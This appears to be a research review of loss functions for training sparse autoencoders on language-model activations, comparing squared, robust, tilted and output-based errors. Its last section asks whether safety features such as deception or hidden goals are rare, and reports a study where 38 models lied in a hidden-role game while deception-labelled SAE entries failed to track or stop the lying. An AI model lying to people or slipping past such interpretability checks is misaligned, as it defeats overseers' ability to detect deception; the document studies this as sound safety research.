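Clipping reduced accuracy in one experiment on mislabelled data and improved it in another. Menon and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, after corrupting each label with 40% probability. Accuracy was 61% without clipping and 57% with batch clipping, compared with 84% for a loss that levels off. In *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026), which studies training that estimates gradients from loss values alone, the clipped model was more accurate than the unclipped one until half the labels were wrong.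 Mislabelled examples also triggered clipping more often than correctly labelled ones. For an SAE, a badly reconstructed token is the counterpart of a mislabelled example, but it may contain a real but rare feature.

Gradient clipping could also distort a comparison between squared and unsquared error. In Anthropic's units, an activation with 2,304 coordinates has a length of about 48, and an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained has an error of length about 26. The gradient with respect to the reconstruction then has length 52 under squared error and 1 under unsquared error. A clipping threshold chosen for one loss could therefore clip the gradient on every batch under the other, or never clip it.

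### Adam

Adam, the optimiser in all these recipes, changes the speed and route of training more than the objective. It divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of that parameter's squared gradients. For a single parameter, every token's gradient is divided by nearly the same number, so a token with error size 50 still has 100 times the effect of one with error size 0.5. Training still settles where the average gradient is zero, the same place as without Adam.

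Adam does change how fast an SAE learns different features. Vafaii and colleagues showed that it cancels differences in gradient size but only partly makes up for differences in frequency. With one token per step, an entry active on a share p of tokens moves at a rate proportional to √p, whatever the size of its gradients. Under plain gradient descent, B's large coefficient makes up for its rarity, but under Adam its entry would move about 32 times more slowly than A's. Larger batches narrow this gap as long as the gradients from all the tokens with the feature point in the same direction.

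Adam also limits the effect of one extreme batch, because a sudden large gradient increases both the numerator and the denominator of the update. With the usual setting, in which the running average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its previous value at each step, a single spike can move a parameter by at most about 32 times the learning rate in total. Lieberum and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.00007, so each coordinate of a dictionary entry can move by at most about 0.002. If all 2,304 coordinates move that far, the entry rotates by about 6°, however large the spike was. A corrupted token that occurs once can't rotate the entry further than this, but a real feature moves it in the same direction each time it appears, so the changes accumulate.

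## Objectives that give more weight to badly reconstructed tokens

Unsquared error, robust errors, length filters and gradient clipping can all reduce the weight of badly reconstructed tokens. An objective can instead give these tokens more weight than squared error does. A token may have a large error because it contains a rare feature with no dictionary entry, and giving that token more weight could help the dictionary learn the feature.

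### Tilted risk

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study a family of objectives with one parameter, the tilt t. If token i has loss ℓᵢ, the tilted risk is

R(t) = (1/t) log [average of exp(tℓᵢ)]

Near t = 0, exp(tℓ) is about 1 + tℓ + t²ℓ²/2. Taking the logarithm and dividing by t gives

R(t) ≈ average loss + (t/2) × variance of the losses

At t = 0, R(t) is the ordinary average of the losses, and a small positive t adds a penalty for uneven losses. When t is large and positive, the exponential of the largest loss dominates the average, so R(t) approaches the largest loss, and when t is large and negative, it approaches the smallest.

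Differentiating R(t) gives a weighted sum of the tokens' gradients, in which token i has the weight

wᵢ = exp(tℓᵢ) / [exp(tℓ₁) + exp(tℓ₂) + …]

For three tokens with losses of 1, 2 and 5, the tilted risk and the weights are:

| t | R(t) | Weight, loss 1 | Weight, loss 2 | Weight, loss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 1.77 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
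| 0.1 | 2.81 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 3.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 4.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The weights depend on t times the differences between losses, so the effect of a given tilt t depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling all activations quadruples every squared error, which has the same effect on the weights as quadrupling t.

For positive t, Li and colleagues give an equivalent definition of R(t). It is the highest average loss that any reweighting of the tokens can produce, after subtracting a penalty for uneven weights. The penalty is 1/t times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new weights and equal ones. A larger t reduces this penalty, so training has to keep the loss low even on data in which the hard tokens are more common.

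Negative tilts give robust errors. If the loss is r² and there is no sparsity penalty, minimising R(t) for negative t is the same as minimising the average of 1 − exp(−|t|r²), which is Welsch's loss with c = 1/√|t|, apart from a constant factor. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi et al., 2024) proves guarantees for negative tilts when the training data contain noisy outliers.

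### High loss and rarity

For positive t, minimising R(t) is the same as minimising the average of exp(tℓ), because the logarithm does not move the minimum. With squared error as the loss, ρ(r) is therefore exp(tr²), and the gain from giving a feature its own entry is

p × exp(ts²) × [exp(ta²) − 1]

The earlier features A (on 10% of tokens, coefficient 1), B (on 0.01%, coefficient 50) and C (on 0.01%, coefficient 1) all have a background error of 1. Under squared error, B is worth more than A if it occurs on at least one token in 25,000. With a tilt of ρ = 0.001, one token in 112,000 is enough, and with ρ = 0.01, one in 70 trillion is enough. Tilting does not help C, because C's gain relative to A's is the same for every ρ. Tilting gives more weight to tokens with high loss, so it helps a rare feature only if the feature's tokens have unusually high losses.

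The factor exp(ts²) also favours features on tokens that the SAE reconstructs badly for other reasons. With a tilt of t = 0.01, a feature on tokens with s = 15 gains about seven times as much as the same feature on tokens with s = 5. Unsquared error instead favours features on tokens that the SAE reconstructs well.

An SAE can also lower its worst errors without giving C an entry of its own. Suppose A and C are at right angles, never occur together and have to share one entry, which points at an angle θ from A towards C. The squared error that the entry leaves is sin²θ on A's tokens and cos²θ on C's. For tilts below ln 1,000, or 6.9, the best angle is 0° and the entry represents A alone. For larger tilts, the best angle satisfies

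sin²θ = ½(1 − 6.9/t)

The angle between the entry and A's feature is 23° at t = 10 and 43° at t = 100, and it approaches 45° as t grows. At t = 100, the error on C's tokens has fallen from 1 to 0.53, while the error on A's has risen from 0 to 0.47. The entry has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with each feature, so it matches neither well. An SAE can therefore have lower errors on rare tokens without having found rare features.

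Noise is another problem. If a token has a large error that no dictionary entry can reduce, a large tilt keeps putting weight on it, and the SAE learns little from the rest of the batch. Tokens with massive activations could have a similar effect if the SAE reconstructs them worse than other tokens. For example, if one such token has an error of size 100 and an ordinary token has an error of size 30, a tilt of only 0.001 would make the first count about 9,000 times as much as the second.

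Computing the tilted risk separately for each batch limits the effect, because a token's weight within its batch can rise from an equal share to at most 1. B occurs in about 34% of batches of 4,096 tokens, so its tokens would get at most 34% of the total weight, up from 0.01%, even if they were the worst reconstructed in every one of those batches. With batches of 64 tokens, the limit is 0.6%.

Tilting the average losses of groups of tokens, such as those from one language or topic, would be less sensitive to noise. In a group of 10,000 tokens, one token with a squared error of 20,000 raises the group's average by only 2. Li and colleagues extend tilting to several levels for data that contain both noisy samples and unbalanced classes. No published SAE appears to use a group-level loss, which would require sorting the tokens into groups first.

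### Tilted SAEs on language models

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) appear to have been the first to train SAEs with a tilted objective. Their loss for each data point is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, and they compute the tilted risk within each batch.

Their first test used a one-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They trained two SAEs with 64 entries each, one with the ordinary average and one with a tilt of 10⁹, which puts nearly all the weight on the worst data point in a batch. Both had about 16 active entries per token. The tilted SAE had lower and less variable errors on rare tokens and a lower maximum error, but a slightly higher average error.

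The tilted SAE's entries also pointed in more varied directions. Muhamed and colleagues needed 40 principal components to account for the variance among them, compared with 21 for the ordinary SAE. They take this as a sign of wider coverage, but random directions are varied too, so this variety is weak evidence that the entries match the model's features.

They also had a language model rate how varied the texts that activated each entry were. The tilted SAE had more entries at both extremes. One was active on many kinds of children's-story text, and another only on the word "an" where it introduces something new. One would expect the broad entries if tilting merges common and rare features, but the narrow ones suggest that something else also happens. TinyStories is also unusually clean, so high loss and rarity may coincide more often there than in web text.

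In the other tests, Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SAE with 16,384 entries for Google's Gemma 2B. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers to search a web corpus for similar documents, and collected 13.9 million tokens. They fine-tuned one copy of the SAE on this text with the ordinary average error and others with tilts of 500 and 10⁹, and did much the same for toxic text.

Muhamed and colleagues counted a token as covered if it was among the ten tokens that at least one entry most strongly promotes in the model's output. After tilted fine-tuning, rare tokens made up a larger share of the covered tokens in both domains. On physics text the share grew with the tilt, while on toxic text the curves for tilts of 500 and 10⁹ overlapped, perhaps because a tilt of 500 already puts most of the weight on a few tokens. They scaled each SAE's total coverage to 1, so the comparison doesn't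 show whether the tilted SAEs covered more rare tokens in absolute terms.

On physics text, tilting also made entries easier to describe. The tilted SAEs had higher interpretability scores than the SAE fine-tuned on the same text with the ordinary average, which scored no better than one fine-tuned on general web text. Muhamed and colleagues attribute the improvement to broader entries. If they are right, an entry that merges several features could also score well.

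The paper's formal argument for interpretability is weaker than its experiments. It argues that tilting shortens the description of an SAE's coefficients, but it assumes the main step, that entries become much less active on a minority of the data and only slightly more active on the majority. The worked example also contains an arithmetic error. Raising the activation probability on 900 majority points from 0.1 to 0.12 adds 0.060 bits per point for each entry, not the paper's 0.031. The corrected increase is 54 bits, slightly more than the 53 bits saved on the 100 minority points, so tilting makes the description longer in this example.

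The paper's best-known practical result, a gain of 12.5 percentage points in worst-group accuracy, came from SAEs that used the ordinary average, without tilting. The task was to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but the classifier had been trained only on male professors and female nurses and had learned to rely on gender. Muhamed and colleagues corrected it by removing SAE entries linked to gender, then measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession. Accuracy was 76.0% with general SAEs and 88.5% with SAEs fine-tuned on 8 million tokens of retrieved text. When they also retrained the classifier after removing the entries, the gap shrank to half a point, 89.0% against 89.5%.

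Muhamed and colleagues note that tilting takes more computation and can be numerically unstable or slow to converge at high tilts. They also note that the specialised SAEs depend on good seed texts and that the method needs testing in more domains. Tilted SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as untilted ones only with 85–100 active entries per token for physics and 100–140 for toxic text.

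### Choosing the training text

Selecting the training text changes p, which no choice of ρ can do. Suppose a medical feature occurs on one token in 100,000, always in medical text, and medical text makes up 1% of the data. Training only on medical text raises the feature's frequency to one in 1,000 and multiplies its gain by 100, however small its coefficient. Data selection therefore helps with features like C.

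Very wide dictionaries still miss some concepts. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million entries had features for only about 60% of them, as O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) note in *Resurrecting the Salmon*. They trained JumpReLU SAEs on activations from two Gemma 2 models, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. At the same sparsity, these SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of their entries matched specific concepts, such as infectious mononucleosis.

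Part of that gain probably comes from the text being more uniform. O'Neill and colleagues standardized the format of their examples so that the SAEs would need fewer dictionary entries for the structure of the text. They used squared error throughout, so their result comes from the data rather than a new loss.

Data selection requires someone to know which domain to look in, which is a serious restriction if the purpose of the SAE is to discover concepts that nobody specified. A tilted objective works without this knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish rare concepts from garbled documents.

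### Training on leftover errors

A second SAE can also learn what the first one missed. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) freeze a general SAE, run it on text from one domain and train a small second SAE to predict the error vector e from the activation x. The final reconstruction is the sum of the two outputs. The second SAE had 1,024 entries, with about five active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens per domain. The table gives the share of variance explained in each domain.

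| Text | Qwen-2.5-7B, first SAE | With second SAE | Llama-3.1-8B, first SAE | With second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 0.716 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 0.657 | 0.713 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.756 |

Adding the second SAE changed both the explained variance and the model's prediction loss on general text by less than 1%. Fine-tuning the whole Qwen SAE on UN debates gave an explained variance of 0.850 on that text, but lowered it from 0.719 to 0.515 on general text.

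Most of the benefit seems to come from the new text and the extra entries. If the second SAE reconstructs the first one's error, e = x − x̂, as ê, its squared error is ‖e − ê‖², which equals ‖x − (x̂ + ê)‖². Training on leftover errors is therefore the same as adding entries to a frozen SAE and training only those, except that in one larger SAE the new entries may compete with the old ones to be active. Koriagin and colleagues also tried the larger SAE, with 1,024 randomly initialised new entries. On UN debates it explained the same share of variance as the two separate SAEs, 0.774, but used 64 active entries per token instead of 61. On general text it explained 0.716, compared with 0.719 for the separate SAEs.

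Training an SAE on the errors left by another does little to help it find rare features if the text stays the same. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a sequence of SAEs in which each one learns the error left by the one before, so that they do not all learn the same features. Features that are already reconstructed well add little to that error, so the next SAE can learn those with the next-largest values of p a². Features like C still come last, as they would in a single wider dictionary.

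### Weighting coordinates by their variance

Weights can also apply to the coordinates of the error vector. Cui and colleagues used an example of two opposing features to show that a perfect reconstruction can hide wrong coefficients, and they propose this weighting as a remedy. An earlier version of their paper, *On the Theoretical Understanding of Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders and Beyond* (2025), already includes the proposal.

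Let f be the vector of true coefficients, f̂ the SAE's coefficients, and W the matrix whose columns are the feature directions, each of length one, so that x = Wf. If the SAE has learned the true directions, its error vector is W(f − f̂). The squared reconstruction error then differs from the squared error in the coefficients by

(f − f̂)ᵀ (WᵀW − I) (f − f̂)

where I is the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are the cosine similarities between features, so the gap comes from interference. In the example of two opposing features, both coefficients came out 0.8 too low. The squared error in the coefficients is therefore 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28, although the reconstruction error is zero.

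Cui and colleagues multiply coordinate k of the error vector by a weight γ_k. If Γ is the diagonal matrix of these weights, this replaces WᵀW in the formula with WᵀΓ²W. They prove that the gap then depends on the weights, and argue that well-chosen weights make it smaller.

But a smaller gap between the two losses doesn't guarantee better coefficients. In the example, the reconstruction error is zero under any weighting, so reweighting changes nothing. WᵀΓ²W also can't equal I when there are more features than coordinates. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* makes the related point that even exact reconstruction with a correct dictionary doesn't guarantee the right coefficients.

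The proposed rule gives larger weights to coordinates that respond to few features and smaller weights to those that mix many. Nobody can directly observe how many features a coordinate responds to in a real model, so Cui and colleagues instead set the weight to γ_k = s_k^α, where s_k is the variance of coordinate k and α is adjustable. In synthetic data with 200 features in 20 coordinates, weighting with α = 1 lowered the error in the coefficients when the features were not very sparse, and the reconstruction stayed about as good.

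On Pythia-160M, they trained TopK SAEs with 32 active entries at each of 12 layers and scored how well descriptions predicted when entries were active. With α = 1, the score rose by 3.8 percentage points on average, from 76.1% to 79.8%, and the gains ranged from 0.8 to 6.9 points. With α = 0.5, the average gain was 1.4 points, and the score fell slightly at two layers. As a rough comparison, the fully trained SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues scored only three points higher than their partly random ones.

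It is unclear how the weights for this experiment were computed. The text defines s_i as the variance of SAE entry i, but the loss needs one weight for each coordinate of the activation. Pythia-160M activations have 768 coordinates, and an SAE 32 times as wide has 24,576 entries. The weights were probably based on the variance of the coordinates, as in the synthetic experiment, but anyone repeating this one would need to check the code.

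If so, the rule does the opposite of whitening, which divides squared errors by the variance. With α = 1, the rule multiplies them by the variance squared. Suppose A, B and C each lie along a separate coordinate, where other features add a variance of 0.05. After accounting for what the offset b absorbs, A's gain is about 900 times C's under plain squared error and about 7,000 times under this rule. Variance weighting would therefore make it harder for rare, small features to get an entry.

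The effect could be extreme where one direction holds most of the variance. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component holds 93.4% of the variance. If that variance were split evenly between two coordinates, each would have about 5,400 times the variance of an ordinary coordinate. With α = 1, an error of 1 in either of them would add as much to the loss as an error of 5,400 in an ordinary coordinate. The high variance in these coordinates comes from massive activations, so it is weak evidence about whether they respond to only a few features.

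Yet the middle layers showed some of the larger gains, 3.8 to 5.4 points at layers 4 to 6. Cui and colleagues may have used longer texts, in which PC1 is less dominant, or left out the tokens with massive activations. Or the SAEs may have learned entries that are easy to describe because they track those tokens. Measuring the reconstruction error outside PC1, with and without the weights, would help distinguish these explanations.

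## Measuring error by its effect on the model's output

Whitening and variance weighting change how much each direction counts, but neither accounts for how the network uses that direction. Errors based on the length r treat all directions as equally important, although some affect the network's output more than others. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) added random vectors to language-model activations and found that a vector's length only weakly predicted the change in the model's prediction loss. Vectors of the same length could differ a thousandfold in their effect, depending on their direction.

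An alternative is to measure an error by how much it changes the model's output, which is a probability distribution over the next token.

### The sensitivity matrix

Let P be the model's original output distribution, and Q the distribution after the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(P_j/Q_j) over all tokens j, weighted by P_j. It is zero only when P and Q are equal.

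The model computes each probability from a score called a logit. Adding u_j to the logit of token j multiplies its probability by exp(u_j), and the model then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Substituting this into the definition gives

KL = log[average of exp(u)] − average of u

where both averages weight token j by P_j. For small u, the first term is about the average of u plus half its variance, by the same expansion as for tilted risk. So

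KL ≈ ½ × variance of u

To express u in terms of the error vector e, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the final layer's activation with respect to x. The logit of token j is the inner product of that final activation with a vector w_j, so u_j is about −w_jᵀJe. Its variance under P gives

KL ≈ ½ eᵀGe, where G = JᵀHJ

and H is the covariance matrix of the vectors w_j under P. Squared error is the special case in which G is the same multiple of the identity matrix for every token.

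Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove this result in *FishBack*. G leaves out the curvature of the layers between x and the output, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) shows that this omission doesn't change the second-order approximation. The curvature term is multiplied by the gradient of the divergence, which is zero when e is zero.

The approximation is accurate for small changes. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared it with the measured divergence in 99 cases across 11 models. The median ratio of measured to predicted divergence was 1.000, and the ratios ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. In 303 tests on Pythia-410M, Picozzi also set a single SAE coefficient to zero. The predicted effects had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured effects, compared with 0.896 for the size of the coefficient. An SAE's whole error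 vector can be larger than these changes, and the approximation may be less accurate there.

Wang and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of G in GPT-2 are very uneven, spanning more than six orders of magnitude. Its effective rank, a soft count of the directions that matter, was typically 2–17% of the 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. For the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, they estimated an effective rank of less than 0.2% of the 4,096 dimensions, or at most about eight. However, that estimate considered only 50 directions, so it could not have exceeded 50, or about 1.2% of the dimensions.

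### A small error that outweighs a large one

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and the model gives each of two possible next tokens a probability of ½. The difference between their logits changes by 2 for each unit of x₁ and by 0.02 for each unit of x₂. With two tokens, the variance of u is P₁P₂ times the square of the change in that difference, so

KL ≈ ½ × ¼ × (2e₁ + 0.02e₂)²

| Error vector | Squared error | KL, approximate | KL, exact |
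|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.120 |
| (0, 10) | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| (0.1, −10) | 100.01 | 0 | 0 |

The error (0, 10) counts 400 times as much as (0.5, 0) under squared error, but about a 25th as much under KL divergence. In the last row, the effects of the two coordinates cancel, so the error leaves the output unchanged. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) describe such directions as invisible to the output in *The Geometric Wall*.

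G also depends on how certain the prediction is. If the model gives one of the two tokens a probability of 99%, P₁P₂ falls from 0.25 to 0.0099, and the same small errors count about 1/25 as much. Measuring error at the output therefore changes how much each token counts, as well as each direction.

For large errors, the order of P and Q matters. For an error of (50, 0), the approximation gives a divergence of 1,250, but the exact value is 49, because the divergence grows only linearly once the logit changes are large, much as Huber's error does with r. With P and Q swapped, the exact value is 0.69 and barely rises for larger errors, so its gradient vanishes, as with Welsch's loss.

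### End-to-end training

Training on the output does not require computing G. It only requires running the rest of the model on the SAE's reconstruction and comparing the result with the original output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) call this end-to-end training in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. Their published formula puts the altered distribution first, which is the order in which the loss levels off.

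Braun and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2, each with 46,080 dictionary entries, an L1 penalty and one of three errors. The standard SAEs minimised squared error, and the KL-only SAEs minimised the KL divergence. The later-layer SAEs minimised the KL divergence plus the squared errors that the reconstruction causes in the activations of all later layers. The table compares three middle-layer SAEs that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

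| SAE | Active entries per token | Entries in use | Rise in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL-only | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Later-layer | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

With the same number of active entries, both kinds of end-to-end SAE increased the prediction loss by less than 45% of the increase caused by standard SAEs, but they took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

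Part of the KL-only advantage may come from reconstructions that produce the same output through different activations in the later layers. The KL-only reconstructions caused much larger squared errors at every later layer, and two runs from different random starts learned quite different dictionaries. Many different reconstructions can produce the same output, so matching the output does not determine the features. The later-layer SAEs largely avoided both problems, and language-model descriptions of their dictionary entries were at least as accurate as those for the standard SAEs.

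The later-layer SAEs also had broader entries. A standard SAE had separate entries for phrases such as "goes by", "led by" and "killed by", while the later-layer SAE had entries active on "by" in many contexts. If the network processes these phrases in the same way, the broader entries describe it better. But the example suggests that training on the output can remove narrow, rarely active entries instead of adding them.

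### A short fine-tune

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found that most of the benefit does not require end-to-end training throughout. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and changed the loss for only the last 25 million tokens, to

½(r² + α × KL)

The factor α is reset for each batch to make the two terms equal. Without α, the terms differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000. This fine-tuning removed 20–50% of the increase in prediction loss caused by the reconstructions. For TopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in about half the time with 40, 80 or 160 active entries, but did worse with 20.

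Little of this gain seems to come from learning missing features. Karvonen got more than half of it from a rank-2 adjustment, which can shift the dictionary entries only along two shared directions and so cannot point many entries at many unrelated features. The full fine-tune changed the decoder more than the encoder in three of the four SAEs examined; the exception was a ReLU SAE with 16,000 entries.

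Fine-tuning had mixed results on SAEBench. ReLU SAEs got better at probing and at changing one attribute of an entity while preserving the others, but worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed less, getting better at removing spurious correlations and worse at changing single attributes. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests, although they preserved the model's predictions about as well.

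Two SAEs can also have similar squared error but affect the model's output very differently. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new SAE design with a "teacher" SAE at several layers. At layers 3 to 6, the new design lowered squared error by 2–5% and KL divergence by 25–55%. At layer 1, it lowered squared error more than KL divergence, by 18% compared with 12%.

### Using gradients to choose the active entries

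Olmo and colleagues kept squared error as the loss and changed how a TopK SAE selects its active entries. Their gradient SAE ranks entry i by

c_i × (1 + β|d_iᵀ∇L|)

where c_i is the entry's coefficient before selection, ∇L is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, and β is 100,000. An entry with little effect on the prediction needs a larger coefficient to be among the k selected. Since only active entries receive gradients, training gradually favours directions with large effects.

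On GPT-2 with 32 active entries per token, gradient SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK SAEs, and their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions slightly less. In gradient SAEs, 34% of entries were never active, compared with 43% in TopK SAEs. Adding a gradient SAE entry's direction to the model's activations raised the probability of the tokens associated with that entry, on average, more than five times as much as doing the same with a TopK SAE entry. Human raters found the entries of both designs similarly easy to interpret.

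One drawback is that the prediction loss depends on the actual next token, so the same activation can have different active entries when a different token follows it.

### Preserving what a readout can recover

The model's later layers use its activations, but a researcher can also use them to fit a linear readout, which predicts some property of the text from a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trains SAEs so that a readout fitted to the reconstructions makes the same predictions as one fitted to the original activations.

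The method needs no labels. For a group of tokens, it draws random target values and fits two ridge regressions (least-squares fits with a penalty on large weights), one on the original activations and one on the reconstructions. The added loss is the squared difference between their predictions, divided by the squared size of the predictions from the original activations. Training still needs the squared reconstruction error, because the added loss is zero when the reconstructions are a rotated copy of the activations, which the rest of the model could not use.

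Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on GPT-2, with the added loss used for only one SAE in each pair. The added loss reduced the difference between readouts on new text by 10.6–11.4% and squared error by 0.06–0.31%. The KL divergence on ordinary text was 1–3% lower. But on a task that requires choosing the correct one of two names, the model was 0.9–2.4 percentage points less accurate with reconstructions from the SAEs trained with the added loss. In a single pair of SAEs on Pythia-160M, classifiers that used up to five entries detected known concepts slightly less well with the added loss than without it.

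The added loss is harsher on rare features than squared error is. For a simplified version that limits the number of directions instead of requiring sparsity, Deshpande proves that omitting a direction with variance v costs

[v/(v + λ)]²

where λ is the ridge penalty. The cost approaches 1 for large v, so even PC1 in GPT-2, with a variance of about 124,000, costs at most four times as much as a direction with v = λ. For small v, however, the cost falls with the square of v. Take λ = 1 and the earlier features A (on 10% of tokens, coefficient 1) and C (on 0.01%, coefficient 1), each along its own direction. Omitting A then costs nearly 700,000 times as much as omitting C, compared with about 900 times under squared error.

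Someone who knows which properties matter can give more weight to the readouts of those properties. In a synthetic test, this weighting reduced the distortion of the chosen readouts by 25% without reducing reconstruction quality. It does not help with properties that nobody thought to protect.

### Features that are rare or have no effect

Output divergence is still an average over tokens. Suppose a feature with direction d is present on a share p of tokens with coefficient a, and the remaining error is unrelated to it. By the local approximation, giving the feature its own entry lowers the average divergence by

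½ p a² g

where g is the average of dᵀGd over the feature's tokens. Apart from the constant ½, g is the only difference from the gain under squared error. C can therefore be worth more than A, which no choice of ρ allowed, but only if the output is more than 1,000 times as sensitive to C's direction. The eigenvalues of G vary enough to make such a gap possible. Tilting the divergence towards the worst-predicted tokens would likewise help C only if omitting it badly disturbed the output.

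Changing how error is measured does not fix the slow learning of rare features either. Vafaii and colleagues analyse errors that weight directions in the same way for every token, with the coefficients held fixed. Under plain gradient descent, the ratio of the fastest learning rate to the slowest is the product of two ratios, one due to the weighting and one due to the feature frequencies. Weighting the directions differently therefore cannot cancel the disadvantage of rare features. Picozzi tested a frequency correction like the one in BeFOND by planting known features in real Pythia-410M activations. With the correction, the average cosine similarity between these features and their matching entries rose from 0.17 to 0.48. The correction used statistics of the coefficients, not the model's output.

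There is little evidence from trained SAEs. Olmo and colleagues found that the median entry was active on 0.43% of tokens in TopK SAEs, 0.24% in gradient SAEs and 1.10% in end-to-end SAEs. This suggests that gradient selection favours narrower entries and end-to-end training broader ones. But the end-to-end figure is hard to reconcile with their count of inactive entries. With 32 active entries per token, a median of 1.10% means that at most about 5,800 entries were in use, but their count implies that about 10,900 of the 15,360 were.

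Under this error, a feature that the model represents has no value if it changes no prediction on the training text, however large or common it is. End-to-end training replaces the activations of a whole text, so a feature that affects only a later word still counts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and Chakraborty, 2026) notes that SAE entries with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the model's behaviour. Training on the output could remove such entries, which is a loss for anyone who wants to know what the model represents as well as what it does.

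Massive activations affect the output because attention sinks depend on them in many models, so this error still depends on them, though much less on their exact size. In the KL-only SAE from the table, the reconstructions of first-token activations were 11% as long as the originals, but the predictions were about as good as with the standard SAE. Braun and colleagues note that the model's own rescaling can make up for the lost length.

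At a later layer, the later-layer SAE reproduced the value along PC1 almost perfectly at the first token, with a correlation of 0.996 between original and reconstruction, but the correlation was only 0.26 at other positions. The values at those other positions had little effect on the model's output. Swapping them for values from other texts changed the output by a divergence of only 0.01, less than for any other of the first 30 principal components. The standard SAE reproduced them anyway. It had a cluster of 593 entries pointing partly away from PC1, nearly 2% of the entries in use, compared with two in the later-layer SAE.

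## Whether safety-relevant features are large, rare or both

Much of the interest in what SAEs miss comes from AI safety. Researchers would like to know whether a model represents deception, harmful intent, a hidden goal or the fact that someone is testing it. An appealing argument connects these features to the choice of reconstruction error:

1. Safety-relevant features are rare.
2. When they are present, they have large coefficients.
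3. Squared error favours rare, large features over common, small ones.
4. So squared error helps an SAE find safety-relevant features, and robust errors make it miss them.

The claim about squared error follows from the gain formulas, though nobody has tested it directly on a language model. The claims about rarity and size are empirical. Checking them for a given feature requires measuring the share of tokens on which it is present and its coefficient relative to the background error. No study of a named safety feature appears to report both, so the evidence is indirect.

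### How rare they are

The most useful data on frequency come from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using squared error and an L1 penalty. They then checked which chemical elements, cities, animals and foods had their own entry. This depended on how often the concept's name occurred in text like the training data. A concept had an even chance of having an entry if its name occurred slightly less than once per N tokens, where N is the number of entries in use. The largest SAE had about 12 million entries in use, so its threshold was slightly less than once per 12 million tokens. By the same rule, an SAE would need about a billion entries in use to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once per billion tokens.

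Such a concept is about 80 times too rare for the largest SAE. If the threshold reflects the best use of a limited dictionary, a larger coefficient could make up for the concept's rarity. The coefficient would have to be about 9 times the typical size under squared error, or about 16 times under unsquared error with a background error three times as large as a typical feature. Under an error that levels off, there might be no coefficient large enough.

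The thresholds were similar in all four categories. Under squared error, a tenfold difference in typical coefficients would shift the threshold a hundredfold, so the categories' typical coefficients probably do not differ that much. But all these concepts are things with one-word names, and deception may behave differently. A combination of other entries can also represent a concept that has no entry of its own. Templeton and colleagues give the example that entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City.

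In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the safety-related examples for unsafe code, sycophantic praise and secrecy come from the smallest SAE, which has about a million entries. Those for backdoors, manipulation, treacherous turns and hiding one's strength come from the largest. The first group may be common enough for a small SAE to learn, and the second may be rarer. This is weak evidence, because the smaller SAEs may also have had entries for the second group.

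These entries mostly respond to text about a subject, and text about lying is not especially rare, but a model's own lying may be. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models in a party game where a player with a secret role wins by lying about it, and every model lied at least once. In Gemma Scope SAEs, entries with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies, and only an entry for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than 100 deception-related entries up or down did not stop the lying, although the same method stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

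DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some models played only twice. The labels may also be wrong. But if the entries do represent deception as a subject, their frequency is weak evidence of how often a feature for the model's own deception would occur in SAE training data, and such a feature might never occur in ordinary web text.

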